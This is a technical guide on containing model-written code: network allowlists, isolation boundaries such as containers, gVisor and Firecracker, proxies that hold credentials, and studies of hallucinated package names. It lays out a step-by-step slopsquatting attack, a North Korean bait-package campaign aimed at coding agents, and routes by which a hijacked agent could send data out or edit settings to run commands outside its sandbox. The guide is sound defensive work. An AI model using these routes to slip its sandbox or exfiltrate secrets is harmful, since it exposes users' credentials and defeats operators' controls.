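Tying a destination to a program stops a model-written script from contacting PyPI directly without blocking pip. How much this helps depends on the language. npm runs on Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the sample policy in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* (2026) lets both `npm` and `node` reach the npm registry. Any JavaScript program that runs on Node.js can therefore reach the registry too.

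Python may have a similar gap. When pip builds a package, it starts the package author's code as a child process, and a proxy that also checks parent processes may treat that code as pip. NVIDIA also warns of a simpler mistake, listing programs with a pattern so broad that it matches every program.

#### Wildcards

Operators often want to allow a group of related hosts with one entry, but the same entry means different things in different products. The table compares the rules in Docker's *Policy concepts*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (for Codex on a user's own machine) and GitHub's *Network Permissions* (for GitHub's agentic workflows). None of these pages has a date.

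| Entry | Docker | Codex on a user's machine | GitHub's agentic workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | that host only | that host only | the host and all its subdomains |
| `*.example.com` | subdomains one level down | subdomains, but not the host itself | the host and all its subdomains |
| `**.example.com` | subdomains at any depth | the host and all its subdomains | not documented |

If an operator moves an allowlist from GitHub to Docker, half of it could stop working. Moving a list from Docker to GitHub is worse, because it admits more hosts than before and nothing fails, so nobody notices. OpenShell refuses to load the broadest patterns, such as `*` alone or `*.com`.

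Products also differ in how they resolve conflicting rules. In Docker's older sandbox, the more specific rule took precedence, so an operator could block `*.example.com` and still allow `api.example.com`. Under Docker's newer rules, a block always overrides a permission, so that exception no longer works. Blocks also override permissions in Codex.

#### Limits on methods

Every web request has a method, such as GET, which retrieves data, or POST and PUT, which usually send it. OpenAI lets operators restrict Codex cloud to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, and OpenShell's read-only setting permits the same three. pip can still install from PyPI under this restriction because it only reads listings and downloads files.

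Git is harder to accommodate because cloning a repository over HTTP requires a POST request, even though the user is only reading. A rule that blocks all POST requests would break `git clone` and any manifest that installs a package straight from a Git repository. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* (undated) allows POST on the path that git uses to fetch and leaves out the path it uses to push.

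To see the method or path of an encrypted request, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again with its own certificate. The sandbox must trust that certificate, and some tools fail behind such a proxy.

Docker allows a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. If the Balanced preset already allows a host, adding a rule that permits GET changes nothing. To limit that host to GET, the operator has to deny the other methods.

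### When the lookup succeeds and the download fails

Suppose an operator wants a sandbox to install Python packages and nothing else. The operator allows `pypi.org`, PyPI's web address, and an agent runs `pip install pandas`.

pip first requests the pandas listing from `pypi.org`, and the proxy lets the request through. The listing gives an address for each of the project's files. pip picks the newest version that suits the sandbox and goes to fetch it, but the address is on `files.pythonhosted.org`. That host isn't on the list, so the proxy refuses the connection. pip installs nothing, and the program still stops at `import pandas`.

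The failure is confusing because the registry appears to work. pip finds the package and chooses a version, and a connection test to `pypi.org` succeeds. Asking for an older version won't help, because PyPI keeps those files on the same blocked host, `files.pythonhosted.org`.

The operator has to allow both hosts, as NVIDIA does in its sample policy for PyPI. GitHub's agentic workflows offer a shortcut, the entry `python`, which stands for all the hosts that Python's package tools need. If an operator lists `pypi.org` by itself, GitHub allows it but shows a warning that recommends `python` instead.

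An allowlist copied from documentation can still omit hosts that package installs need. Docker's older *Network policies* page includes a sample policy that Docker says will let agents install packages. The policy allows `*.pypi.org` but omits `files.pythonhosted.org`. According to the same page, `*.example.com` does not match `example.com`, so `*.pypi.org` doesn't cover `pypi.org` either, and pip would fail on its first request.

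OpenAI's preset list for Codex cloud contains `pypi.org` and `pythonhosted.org`. This presumably works because each entry also covers its subdomains. But in Codex's proxy for a user's own machine, an entry matches only the exact host. An operator who copied the preset into that proxy could look up packages on `pypi.org`, but downloading them from `files.pythonhosted.org` would fail.

### How far an allowlist contains a program

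An allowlist stops some attacks. A sandbox that could reach only PyPI's two hosts would have downloaded the malicious LiteLLM release but blocked the connection to the attackers' server, so any stolen credentials would have stayed in the sandbox. The allowlists that ship with products are much longer, which gives attackers more options.

#### Hosts that accept uploads

Many allowed hosts let users upload content. Docker's older page warns that allowing `github.com` gives access to everything on it, including any user's content, and that an agent could send data out through it. The Trusted list for Claude Code includes `github.com` and `gist.github.com`, where people share short pieces of text and code.

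An operator can limit the sandbox to read-only HTTP methods on hosts from which it only needs to download. This makes uploads harder but doesn't rule them out. An operator can also allow only part of a site. GitHub's firewall, for example, can allow a specific path, such as one project's folder on a package server, and block the rest of the server. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

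#### Wildcards for cloud providers

The Trusted list also includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`. Amazon and Google use these domains for their own services, but their customers also keep files there. An operator who allows `*.amazonaws.com` is therefore trusting Amazon's customers as well as Amazon, and an attacker can easily become a customer. Docker's Balanced preset has similarly allowed `*.blob.core.windows.net`, the domain for Microsoft's cloud storage, since version 0.35.0, according to an earlier edition of Docker's *Local policy*.

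The default list probably includes these entries because many development tools download files from cloud storage, and some builds would fail without them. An operator who knows which programs will run can be stricter. In Claude Code, the operator can choose Custom, leave the default list unticked and enter only the hosts that the project uses. If a project needs one storage bucket on Amazon, the operator can often allow that bucket's hostname instead of the wildcard.

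#### Any package on the registry

A domain allowlist controls which registries the sandbox can reach, but not which packages it downloads from them. PyPI served the malicious LiteLLM releases from the same hosts as pandas, so every allowlist described above would have let them in. These allowlists would also let in a package that an attacker has registered under a name that models tend to invent.

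A proxy that reads URL paths could allow only the listings of chosen packages, but the operator would have to add every transitive dependency and update the rules as dependencies change. A mirror that holds a chosen set of packages achieves the same restriction with less work, because pip can resolve dependencies within the set. I think this is the strongest argument for running a mirror when sandboxes contain valuable data.

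#### Traffic that takes another route

The list does not cover all traffic. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, GitHub operations go through a separate proxy, and connectors, which link the model to outside services such as an issue tracker, run through Anthropic's servers. Both work even when the operator sets network access to None, as does the session's connection to Anthropic's models. Data can therefore still get out if the operator picks None but leaves a connector to a chat service switched on.

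The GitHub proxy keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, lets the agent push only to the branch it is working on, and restricts GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. Anthropic advises users to remove connectors they don't need.

Other products have similar gaps. GitHub's firewall covers the commands that Copilot runs, but not the setup steps or the servers that connect Copilot to outside tools. Codex's web search tool has a separate setting and by default returns stored results from OpenAI's index instead of fetching live pages. ChatGPT's container had no outbound network access when Willison examined it, but a separate tool could download files into it. That tool rejected addresses that had not already appeared in the conversation.

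GitLab's list of permitted destinations has no effect if the sandbox can't start, for example because the job lacks the necessary privileges. The agent then runs without the sandbox, and the job log shows a warning. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead, but GitLab cautions that the setting can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own images or setup scripts.

### Arriving at a shorter list

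OpenAI warns that finding the right domains to allow may take some trial and error. The proxy's log makes this easier. NVIDIA suggests starting an OpenShell sandbox with a small policy, watching for refused connections, and adding the ones that the work requires. The operator can change the network rules while the sandbox is running. In a trial sandbox with nothing to steal, the operator can also use OpenShell's audit setting, which logs violations of the rules on web requests but lets the requests through. This setting is risky in any other sandbox.

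Docker instead builds the list by asking the user for approval whenever a program tries a new destination. An approved destination stays open until somebody removes the rule. NVIDIA's security testers consider standing approval inadequate and want a fresh decision each time. But they also warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading, and asking every time would surely make that worse. An operator can avoid much of the problem by settling the list during the trial, so that requests are rare enough that users read them.

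An operator who moves a sandbox may have to enter its network rules again. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* (undated) notes that Docker doesn't copy the rules on a user's machine to its cloud sandboxes.

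## Choosing the isolation boundary

Network rules control where a program can connect, but a program can also do damage on the machine that runs it, called the host. The host contains files, memory and often other people's programs. The isolation boundary is the mechanism that separates the program from the host.

Isolation boundaries differ mainly in how much of the host the program shares. The most important difference is whether it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. Programs send requests to the kernel through system calls, for example to open a file. A bug in the kernel code that handles these calls can let a hostile program take control of the whole machine. Stronger boundaries therefore keep the program from calling the host's kernel directly.

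### Operating-system rules on a process

The lightest boundary runs the program as an ordinary process on the host and has the operating system block certain actions. Anthropic documented a sandbox of this kind for Claude Code in October 2026. It covers the shell commands the agent runs on a user's machine and is off by default. It uses the built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS and the bubblewrap tool on Linux.

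Suppose the agent runs `pip install pandas`. The operating system applies the limits to pip and to every process that pip starts, including a package's build script. By default, these processes can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Hiding files from them takes further rules. The user can block reads of the home directory, for example, or list credential files and environment variables to withhold. (Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords.)

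File rules and network rules depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network rules, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys. Without file rules, it could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

This boundary should add very little time, since there is no second kernel to start. Compiled packages load as they normally would on that machine. Installs that need root, the administrator account, can fail. For example, `apt install`, which adds system libraries on Ubuntu, fails because it writes outside the permitted directories. Some tools can't work inside the sandbox at all, and the user can exempt them. Anthropic gives `docker compose` as an example, but warns that an exempted command has the user's full access. An agent that can edit the file `docker compose` reads can therefore use it to run its own instructions outside the sandbox.

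The agent's file-editing tools and local connectors run outside this sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has turned on the `failIfUnavailable` setting.

### Containers that share the host's kernel

A container gives a program its own file system, process list and network interfaces, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the Linux features that containers rely on. Namespaces give each container a separate view of the system, control groups limit its processor time and memory, and a filter called seccomp blocks chosen system calls.

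That filter is hard to set well. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224. A tight filter breaks some packages, and a loose one leaves most of the kernel exposed. An operator who doesn't know in advance what the model will install has to choose a fairly loose filter.

AWS's June 2026 announcement, *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, states that containers launch in seconds but need a lot of extra hardening before they can safely run untrusted code. AWS was introducing an alternative to containers, so it had a reason to stress this weakness, but the weakness does follow from the fact that containers share the host's kernel.

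Packages behave in a container much as they do on an ordinary Linux machine. Compiled extensions load, and the operator can install system libraries as root while building the image. The agent is safer running as an ordinary user. According to Anthropic in November 2026, Claude Code won't start as root on Linux or macOS if the user has turned off permission prompts. An agent without root can still run `pip install`, but it can't add system libraries such as libzbar0, which pyzbar needs, so these belong in the image.

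### Containers with their own kernel layer

gVisor is an open-source project that puts a second kernel, written from scratch in the language Go, between the program and the host. It runs on the host as an ordinary program and catches every system call from the sandbox. gVisor's developers give the example of a program that asks for its own process number. gVisor looks the number up in its own table and returns it, without making any call to the host's kernel. Other requests do lead to host calls, but gVisor makes them itself, from a short list of permitted ones. To break out, an attacker would have to defeat both kernels, which have no code in common.

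The drawback is that a program can't use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that they implement common functions and leave out specialised ones for particular file systems or network devices. pandas is unlikely to need those. A package that controls a particular device or builds its own network packets is more likely to fail.

gVisor doesn't have to boot a full Linux kernel or reserve a fixed amount of memory, as a virtual machine usually does. But every system call takes a detour. In a May 2024 version of its introduction, gVisor warned that programs that make many system calls may run slowly. Installing a package means writing many small files, each of which takes several calls, so installs will probably slow down more than calculations will.

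gVisor plugs into Docker as an alternative way to run containers, so an operator can usually keep the same images. There is an easy way to check that it is active. The command `dmesg` prints the kernel's log, and under gVisor the log is a list of invented start-up messages such as "Searching for needles in stacks".

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. The program inside can use every feature of that kernel because the isolation boundary is at the simulated hardware. Ordinary virtual machines have high overhead, so AWS built Firecracker, which runs lightweight ones, for services that run many customers' code on one server. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with over 1.4 million for QEMU, the usual program for running virtual machines.

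Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker virtual machine starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and uses about 3 MB of memory beyond what the program gets, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. The fast start depends on a stripped-down kernel, and the standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel added 900 milliseconds. Firecracker handled about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000, and network speed fell from 44 to about 15 gigabits a second. These measurements date from 2020, and the developers expected to improve the disk figures, so an operator should measure a current version.

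A sandbox also has to start Python and load its packages before it is useful. AWS shortens this step in Lambda MicroVMs, the service it announced in June 2026. It builds an image from the operator's instructions, starts the application, and saves the memory and disk as a snapshot. Each new machine resumes from that snapshot. AWS calls the launch near-instant, while *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026) says it takes seconds. Since every machine starts from the same state, AWS warns that applications may need changes if they create unique values or open connections while starting. A password loaded before the snapshot would presumably also be in every copy.

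Small virtual machines cause the fewest problems for packages. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed to run in Firecracker, apart from software that needs specific hardware. Installs that need root also work, and AWS says its MicroVMs allow installing system packages. But at launch, Lambda MicroVMs ran only on ARM64 chips, so a package with prebuilt files only for Intel-type processors would have to be built from source.

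### WebAssembly runtimes

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that runs inside another program, usually a web browser or Node.js. Pyodide, the browser build of Python, uses it. *PEP 776*, a Python design document (Chatham, 2025), explains that JavaScript code supplies all the system calls, including those for the file system. In a browser, Pyodide keeps its packages in an in-memory file system, separate from the user's disk.

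Pyodide's command-line version, which runs on Node.js, can be far less isolated than Pyodide is elsewhere. It mounts the host's entire file system before Python starts so that ordinary virtual environments work. Running model-written code this way exposes every file the user can read.

Of the five boundaries, WebAssembly restricts packages the most. According to Pyodide's *FAQ* (undated), packages written purely in Python usually work, but those that need threads, raw network connections or subprocesses don't, although the requests library has a special fallback. A program can't start another program, so `apt install` and packages that call command-line tools don't work.

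Packages with compiled extensions need a separate build for Pyodide. Pyodide's maintainers used to build and host more than 300 of these packages. Since April 2026, PyPI has accepted such builds from package authors under a standard called *PEP 783*. Willison (2026), in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, counted 28 packages that had used the new route by mid-June. Each build targets a particular range of Pyodide versions, according to Pydantic's guide for package authors. An operator who upgrades Pyodide may therefore have to wait for new builds.

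In a browser, Pyodide downloads and unpacks every package again each time it starts. This delays every run of a program that loads pandas, but not programs that need only the standard library.

### One install script in five sandboxes

Suppose an agent is working on the code for an online shop. The project folder includes a `.env` file with the database password. The operator makes the folder available in the sandbox and sets an environment variable containing a token for the payment service. The host is the developer's laptop, which has an SSH key in the home directory. The agent then installs a package whose install script reads every file and environment variable it can find.

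| Boundary | Source code, database password and payment token | SSH key on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Process rules | readable | readable unless a rule hides it |
| Container | readable | absent unless the operator mounts it |
| gVisor | readable | absent unless the operator mounts it |
| Small virtual machine | readable | absent unless the operator copies or mounts it |
| Pyodide in a browser | readable if loaded into Pyodide | absent unless loaded into Pyodide |
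| Pyodide's command line on Node.js | readable | readable |

Under process rules, the script runs on the laptop under the developer's account. The default limits on writing don't stop it from reading files. If the user has listed the SSH key and the payment token as credentials to withhold, the script can't get them, but it can still get any password stored in an unlisted file.

In a container, the script searches a different file system, made up of the image and whatever the operator has mounted. It finds the project folder there and the token in its environment variables. It would find both under gVisor or Firecracker too. Those boundaries would matter if the script attacked the kernel, but it only opens files that it has permission to open.

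Pyodide differs in that it unpacks prebuilt wheels in the browser and runs no install script. An attacker would instead put malicious code in the package's main module. That code would run at the first import and could then read anything the page had loaded into Pyodide's file system.

The damage therefore depends largely on what the operator puts in the sandbox. gVisor's developers say that an attacker who takes over a program in the sandbox still has everything the sandbox was set up to access. An allowlist may stop the script from sending the password out, though the long default allowlists leave it several routes. The script can also change the shop's source code if the folder is writable, as the agent in OpenAI's example did to Prettier.

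### What to put inside

The simplest way to protect a file is to leave it out of the sandbox. An agent that fixes a page layout doesn't need the database password, so the operator can copy the project without `.env` or supply a version with made-up values. A test database with invented customers is a good substitute for the real one. Mounting a single project folder is much safer than mounting the home directory, which may contain keys, browser data and other projects.

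The program needs to read some files but not change them. Mounting these files read-only protects them from damage but doesn't keep their contents secret. For a data-analysis task, the operator can mount the input data read-only and provide an empty, writable folder for results. pip also needs somewhere to write, so the Python environment should be outside the read-only folder.

If the agent has to edit code, the operator can give it a separate copy and have someone review the changes before using them. The review should cover more than source files, because Anthropic warns that a session could alter Claude Code's settings files, leaving commands that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which runs all of Claude Code under process-level restrictions, blocks many such changes. On Linux, however, the runtime sets up part of this protection at startup,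 and that part doesn't cover projects the agent creates or downloads later, so Anthropic recommends checking those too.

Environment variables are an especially poor place for secrets because every program in the sandbox normally inherits them. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, any command can read the variables the operator has set, and anyone who uses a shared environment can read its variables. Anthropic noted in July 2026 that these environments had no dedicated store for secrets and advised against putting credentials in them.

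### Credentials that stay outside

Sometimes an agent needs access to a private service, such as the code host where its project is stored. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the credential to each request, so that the agent can use the service without having the password. The GitHub proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions works this way. Anthropic describes the exchange, which for a `git push` goes like this:

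1. Git, running inside the virtual machine, sends its request with a limited credential that belongs to the session.
2. The GitHub proxy, outside the machine, checks that credential and whether the push is to the session's current branch.
3. The proxy replaces the limited credential with the user's real GitHub token and passes the request on to GitHub.

Programs often read a GitHub token from the variables `GH_TOKEN` or `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If the user hasn't set them and the proxy is handling authentication, both contain the text `proxy-injected`. The malicious install script would get only that text, which it couldn't use elsewhere. If the user has set a real token, the script gets that token.

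The proxy prevents theft of the token but not its misuse during the session. The install script runs on the same machine as the agent, so it could probably send requests through the proxy too. It might read private repositories attached to the session or push altered code to the working branch. The operator should therefore attach only the repositories the task needs and have someone review the branch before merging it.

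This arrangement also breaks a few legitimate programs. A script that reads `GITHUB_TOKEN` and tries to use it directly gets only the placeholder. A setup script that downloads a tool from the releases of an unattached repository gets an error, even if the repository is public.

Operators can use the same design for other services, such as a private package registry, if they run a proxy that adds the right credential. The proxy should also restrict what each request may do, since a token that can both read and publish packages is dangerous even if nobody can copy it.

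### Throwing the sandbox away

A malicious package can leave files behind or keep a process running. The operator can remove both by deleting the sandbox after each task and starting the next task from a clean image. Each Claude Code cloud session starts in a new virtual machine with a fresh copy of the project, and packages the agent installs in one session don't carry over to the next.

Packages installed by the setup script do carry over to later sessions. Anthropic saves the file system after the script runs and starts new sessions from that copy for roughly seven days. This makes sessions start faster, but a malicious package installed by the script would be in every session started from the copy. An operator who finds one should remove it from the setup script, which also causes Anthropic to rebuild the copy.

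Reusing a running sandbox saves still more time but carries more risk. AWS's Lambda service reuses a machine for successive runs of the same customer's function, which Agache and colleagues show with a small program whose counter keeps rising from one run to the next. Data from an earlier user would persist in the same way, so an operator shouldn't pass a used sandbox between users. Data can also persist when a sandbox is suspended. Lambda MicroVMs keep their memory, disk and running programs while suspended. They can run for at most eight hours in total, and AWS tells operators to terminate the machine when the session ends.

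Under process rules, the program runs on the real machine, so the operator has no separate environment to discard afterward. Anything the program wrote in the permitted directories remains there.

Deleting a sandbox doesn't retrieve data that has already left it. After an incident, the operator also has to replace every credential that was in the sandbox and check what the session pushed or published.

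### Matching the boundary to the programs

Process rules are a reasonable start for a developer who watches an agent work on a personal machine. They are quick to set up and rarely interfere with packages that install into the project folder. Anthropic doesn't consider its shell sandbox sufficient for fully unattended runs, because the sandbox doesn't cover the agent's other tools. A container is better for unattended runs, and it suits a company whose agents work only on the company's own code.

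An operator who runs code for many customers on the same servers needs more separation than an ordinary container provides. The choice is mostly between gVisor and small virtual machines, with a separate sandbox for each customer. It is hard to say which is safer. Agache and colleagues argue that a virtual machine exposes a smaller and simpler boundary than a general-purpose kernel does. gVisor's developers say that the code that simulates hardware can be more complex than a simple system call, so virtualisation doesn't make a system safer by itself. A virtual machine is probably more compatible with unpredictable model-written code because it runs a real Linux kernel. gVisor is the easier choice where the operator can't use hardware virtualisation, as is often the case inside rented cloud machines.

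Pyodide in a browser suits short calculations on data the user already has, especially in teaching. It is a poor choice for an agent that installs software as it works. For example, the chemistry agent that installed Java partway through its task could not have done so in Pyodide.

Every kind of boundary has had flaws. The online course *Hands-On Firecracker* (iximiuz Labs, undated), for example, was suspended because of serious vulnerabilities in Linux and its virtualisation component. Operators therefore need to install updates promptly, and many use more than one boundary. Firecracker's own process is limited to 24 system calls and a list of approved device requests, in case a program breaks out of the virtual machine. Combining boundaries can weaken one of them, though. For example, Claude Code's shell sandbox needs a less strict setting to run inside an unprivileged container.

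## Checking that a named package exists and is the one intended

Isolation limits the damage a bad package can do, but operators would rather not install one at all. A sandbox may fetch a bad package because the model got the name wrong. The model may produce a hallucinated package name, a name that no package had at the time. It may also name a real package that does something unrelated, or one that attackers published as bait.

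A hallucinated package name becomes dangerous when somebody registers it. Until then it usually does no harm, because pip can't find the package on PyPI and the installation fails.

### How slopsquatting works

Slopsquatting means registering a hallucinated package name so that later installs fetch the registrant's code. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of popular package names. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

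*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes how such an attack would work. Suppose people often ask models for a program that reads bank statements.

1. An attacker asks a model for such programs many times, in different words.
2. The attacker looks up every package name in the answers and keeps those missing from the registry.
3. The attacker registers one of these names and uploads a malicious package. Anyone with an email address can do this on PyPI or npm.
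4. Later, somebody else asks for a similar program, and the model writes the same name.
5. The sandbox installs the attacker's package, and its code runs during installation or at the first import.

The attack works only if models repeat the package names they invent, which they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a hallucinated name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the persistent names by rerunning prompts.

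### How often models invent package names

In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages that OpenAI's commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

Few of the invented package names looked like typing errors. Of the invented Python names, 13.4% were within two characters of a real package, and nearly half differed by six or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had suggested for Python code.

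Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated Spracklen and colleagues' study with five newer models. Churilov used the original prompts and collected one answer per prompt from each model in April 2026, for a total of 199,840 answers. A program extracted package names from the install commands and import lines. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, corrects and replaces the figures in the first three.

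In November, Churilov looked up each remaining candidate in PyPI or npm, using two methods on two days. A name counted as hallucinated if no such package existed when the model wrote it, even if someone registered it later.

| Model | Share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
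| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of mentions but the lowest share of answers. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an empty answer can't contain an invented package.

These rates are close to those of the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking models to list packages, while Churilov took them from import lines. The gap between the best open and commercial models seems to have closed, since DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, did about as well as the others.

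All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's naming conventions are less regular, which leaves a model more ways to combine familiar words into a wrong name. The study didn't test this explanation.

The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. The models also had to answer without searching a registry, and an agent that can search may invent fewer names.

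#### Names that all five models invent

In 2024, 81% of the invented package names were each produced by only one model. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of models from four companies.

Attackers cannot register some of the 104 shared names. npm lets an organisation own a scope, a prefix that only its members can publish under, and four of the shared names are in such scopes. In another example from Churilov's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to load `@opentelemetry/auto`. That package does not exist, but the OpenTelemetry project owns the scope, so no outsider can create it. PyPI has no scopes, although it prohibits some names.

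#### Correct imports that counted as inventions

Invented package names are hard to count because a package's import name can differ from the name used to install it. For example, a program that needs Pillow correctly contains `import PIL`, so a researcher who treats every import as a package name may record an error that the model didn't make.

Churilov's earlier versions counted some correct imports as hallucinations because an import name can differ from its package name. The fourth version translates import names with the pipreqs table and no longer counts any that belong to a real package. This removed between 144 and 207 hallucinated mentions per model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it removed 189 and left 1,098. The table covers only common packages, so some correct imports are probably still counted as hallucinations.

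The correction does not apply to install commands. `import PIL` is correct, but `pip install PIL` tries to install whatever package has that name, so Churilov still counts such names when they appear in install commands.

Standard library modules can cause the same kind of error. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 24.7% for eight models in Python. The rate would have been 32.3% if standard library modules had counted as missing packages. Some of the models were very small, which may explain why the rate is so much higher than Churilov's.

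#### Small models and leading prompts

An operator who runs a small model locally can expect more invented package names, especially in response to prompts that encourage them. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 one-line requests for Python code to Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. About 140 of the requests were ordinary tasks, and another 105 were adversarial. Some of the adversarial requests named packages that didn't exist, and others used leading wording, such as asking for the newest and most capable library for a job.

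A detector checked the packages in each answer, and the model got one retry if the detector flagged any. After the retry, the model still had a flagged package in 0% to 10% of cases in the groups of routine tasks, and in 40% to 73% of cases in the most adversarial groups. Each group had 5 to 30 prompts, so the individual percentages are uncertain.

They are probably also too high. Of the 179 flagged names, 90 existed on PyPI, and the most frequent was `pil`, with 36 flags. By my count, 54 of those 90 were names that a correct program would import, including `faiss`, `tabula` and `skimage`. The detector translated import names only when PyPI had no package with that name, so it may have flagged much correct code. The rise as prompts became more leading is probably real, though, since the other 89 flagged names had no package on PyPI.

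The model was fairly resistant to prompts that asked for fictitious packages by name. Across ten such prompts, it used real alternatives in six cases and proposed the requested name only once.

Text that leads a model to invent packages can also come from files that an agent reads. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) found that harmless-looking instructions in agent skills, files that tell an agent how to do a type of task, can sharply raise the rate of invented packages. Spira, Cohen and colleagues found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) that models also invent code repository owners and skill names.

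### How many invented names somebody registers

Churilov's models produced 2,282 names of packages that did not exist. By 7 November 2026, about six months later, somebody had registered 25 of them (1.1%).

Churilov tested whether publishing such names attracts registrants after an accidental disclosure. The list of names that all the models shared, meant only for PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, was in a public repository from 30 April 2026 until November. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each. The main comparison, between names of similar length and frequency, found no registrations among 87 published names and two among 101 unpublished ones. With groups this small, the test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

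A registered name isn't necessarily malicious. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register names, sometimes to keep attackers from getting them.

A high download count doesn't show that a package is the one intended either. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* describes an experiment in which the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. It had over 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the faulty install command into the documentation of one of its projects.

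Churilov found that models also suggest at least 23 names that had hosted malware. npm had replaced the malware with harmless placeholders for 13 of them, and PyPI had removed the packages for the other ten.

#### An estimate for 10,000 programs

Suppose a sandbox runs 10,000 programs from models like Churilov's five. On average, 2.7% of their answers contained an invented name, so about 270 programs would ask for a package that doesn't exist. (Leaving out the answers with no usable code would raise this to about 310.)

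If registration is unrelated to how often a name recurs, about 3 of those 270 programs (1.1%) would try to install a package whose name somebody registers within six months. The installation would fail in the other 267.

An attacker would prefer names that recur often, and a single well-chosen name could raise the estimate well above 3 programs in 10,000. In Churilov's data, the names that all five models share were no more likely to be registered than other names, but there are too few registrations to rule out such a preference. Most of the registered packages may be harmless, though. Counting only the package with confirmed malware would lower the estimate to about 0.1 programs in 10,000.

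Averaged over the five models, 4.7% of Python answers contained an invented package name, compared with 0.8% of JavaScript answers. For 10,000 Python programs, the same calculation gives about 470 missing packages, of which somebody would register about 6 at PyPI's slightly higher registration rate. For 10,000 JavaScript programs, it gives about 76 missing packages and less than one registration.

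### An invented name that spread by copying

In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found that an invented package name, `react-codeshift`, had spread widely. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 model-written skills to a public repository. At least two of the skills included instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`. npx comes with npm and can download a package and run it in one step.

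No package called react-codeshift existed. Eriksen thinks a model had combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which both automatically change source code. Other people copied the skills, mostly by copying the whole repository, and the command eventually appeared in 237 repositories. One copy was a Japanese translation.

Eriksen registered react-codeshift on 14 January 2026 and published a harmless placeholder. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to registry copies and security scanners. Such downloads usually stop after a day, but the package kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skills. That seems likely, although people pasting the command would add to the download count in the same way.

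As far as anyone knows, the model invented this name only once. The copies then spread it to agents whose models might never have produced it, so testing the model in a sandbox would not reveal such a name. An operator should also search skills, documentation and setup scripts for install commands and check every package in those commands.

### A real package that attackers built as bait

Some malicious packages don't rely on invented names. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink and attributes to a North Korean group.

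On 28 February 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added the package `@solana-launchpad/sdk` to openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trader. The package existed, offered functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malware itself. But npm also installed its dependency, `@validate-sdk/v2`, which searched for files containing secrets and sent them to the attackers.

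The two layers made the campaign hard to stop. When npm removed an earlier malicious dependency on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it. The bait stayed on npm and kept any reputation it had built up.

Pezo thinks the attackers aimed the packages at coding agents, because their documentation described them as ideal for particular tasks. The commit doesn't show whether the model or the person working with it chose the package. Either way, a check for hallucinated names would not have flagged it.

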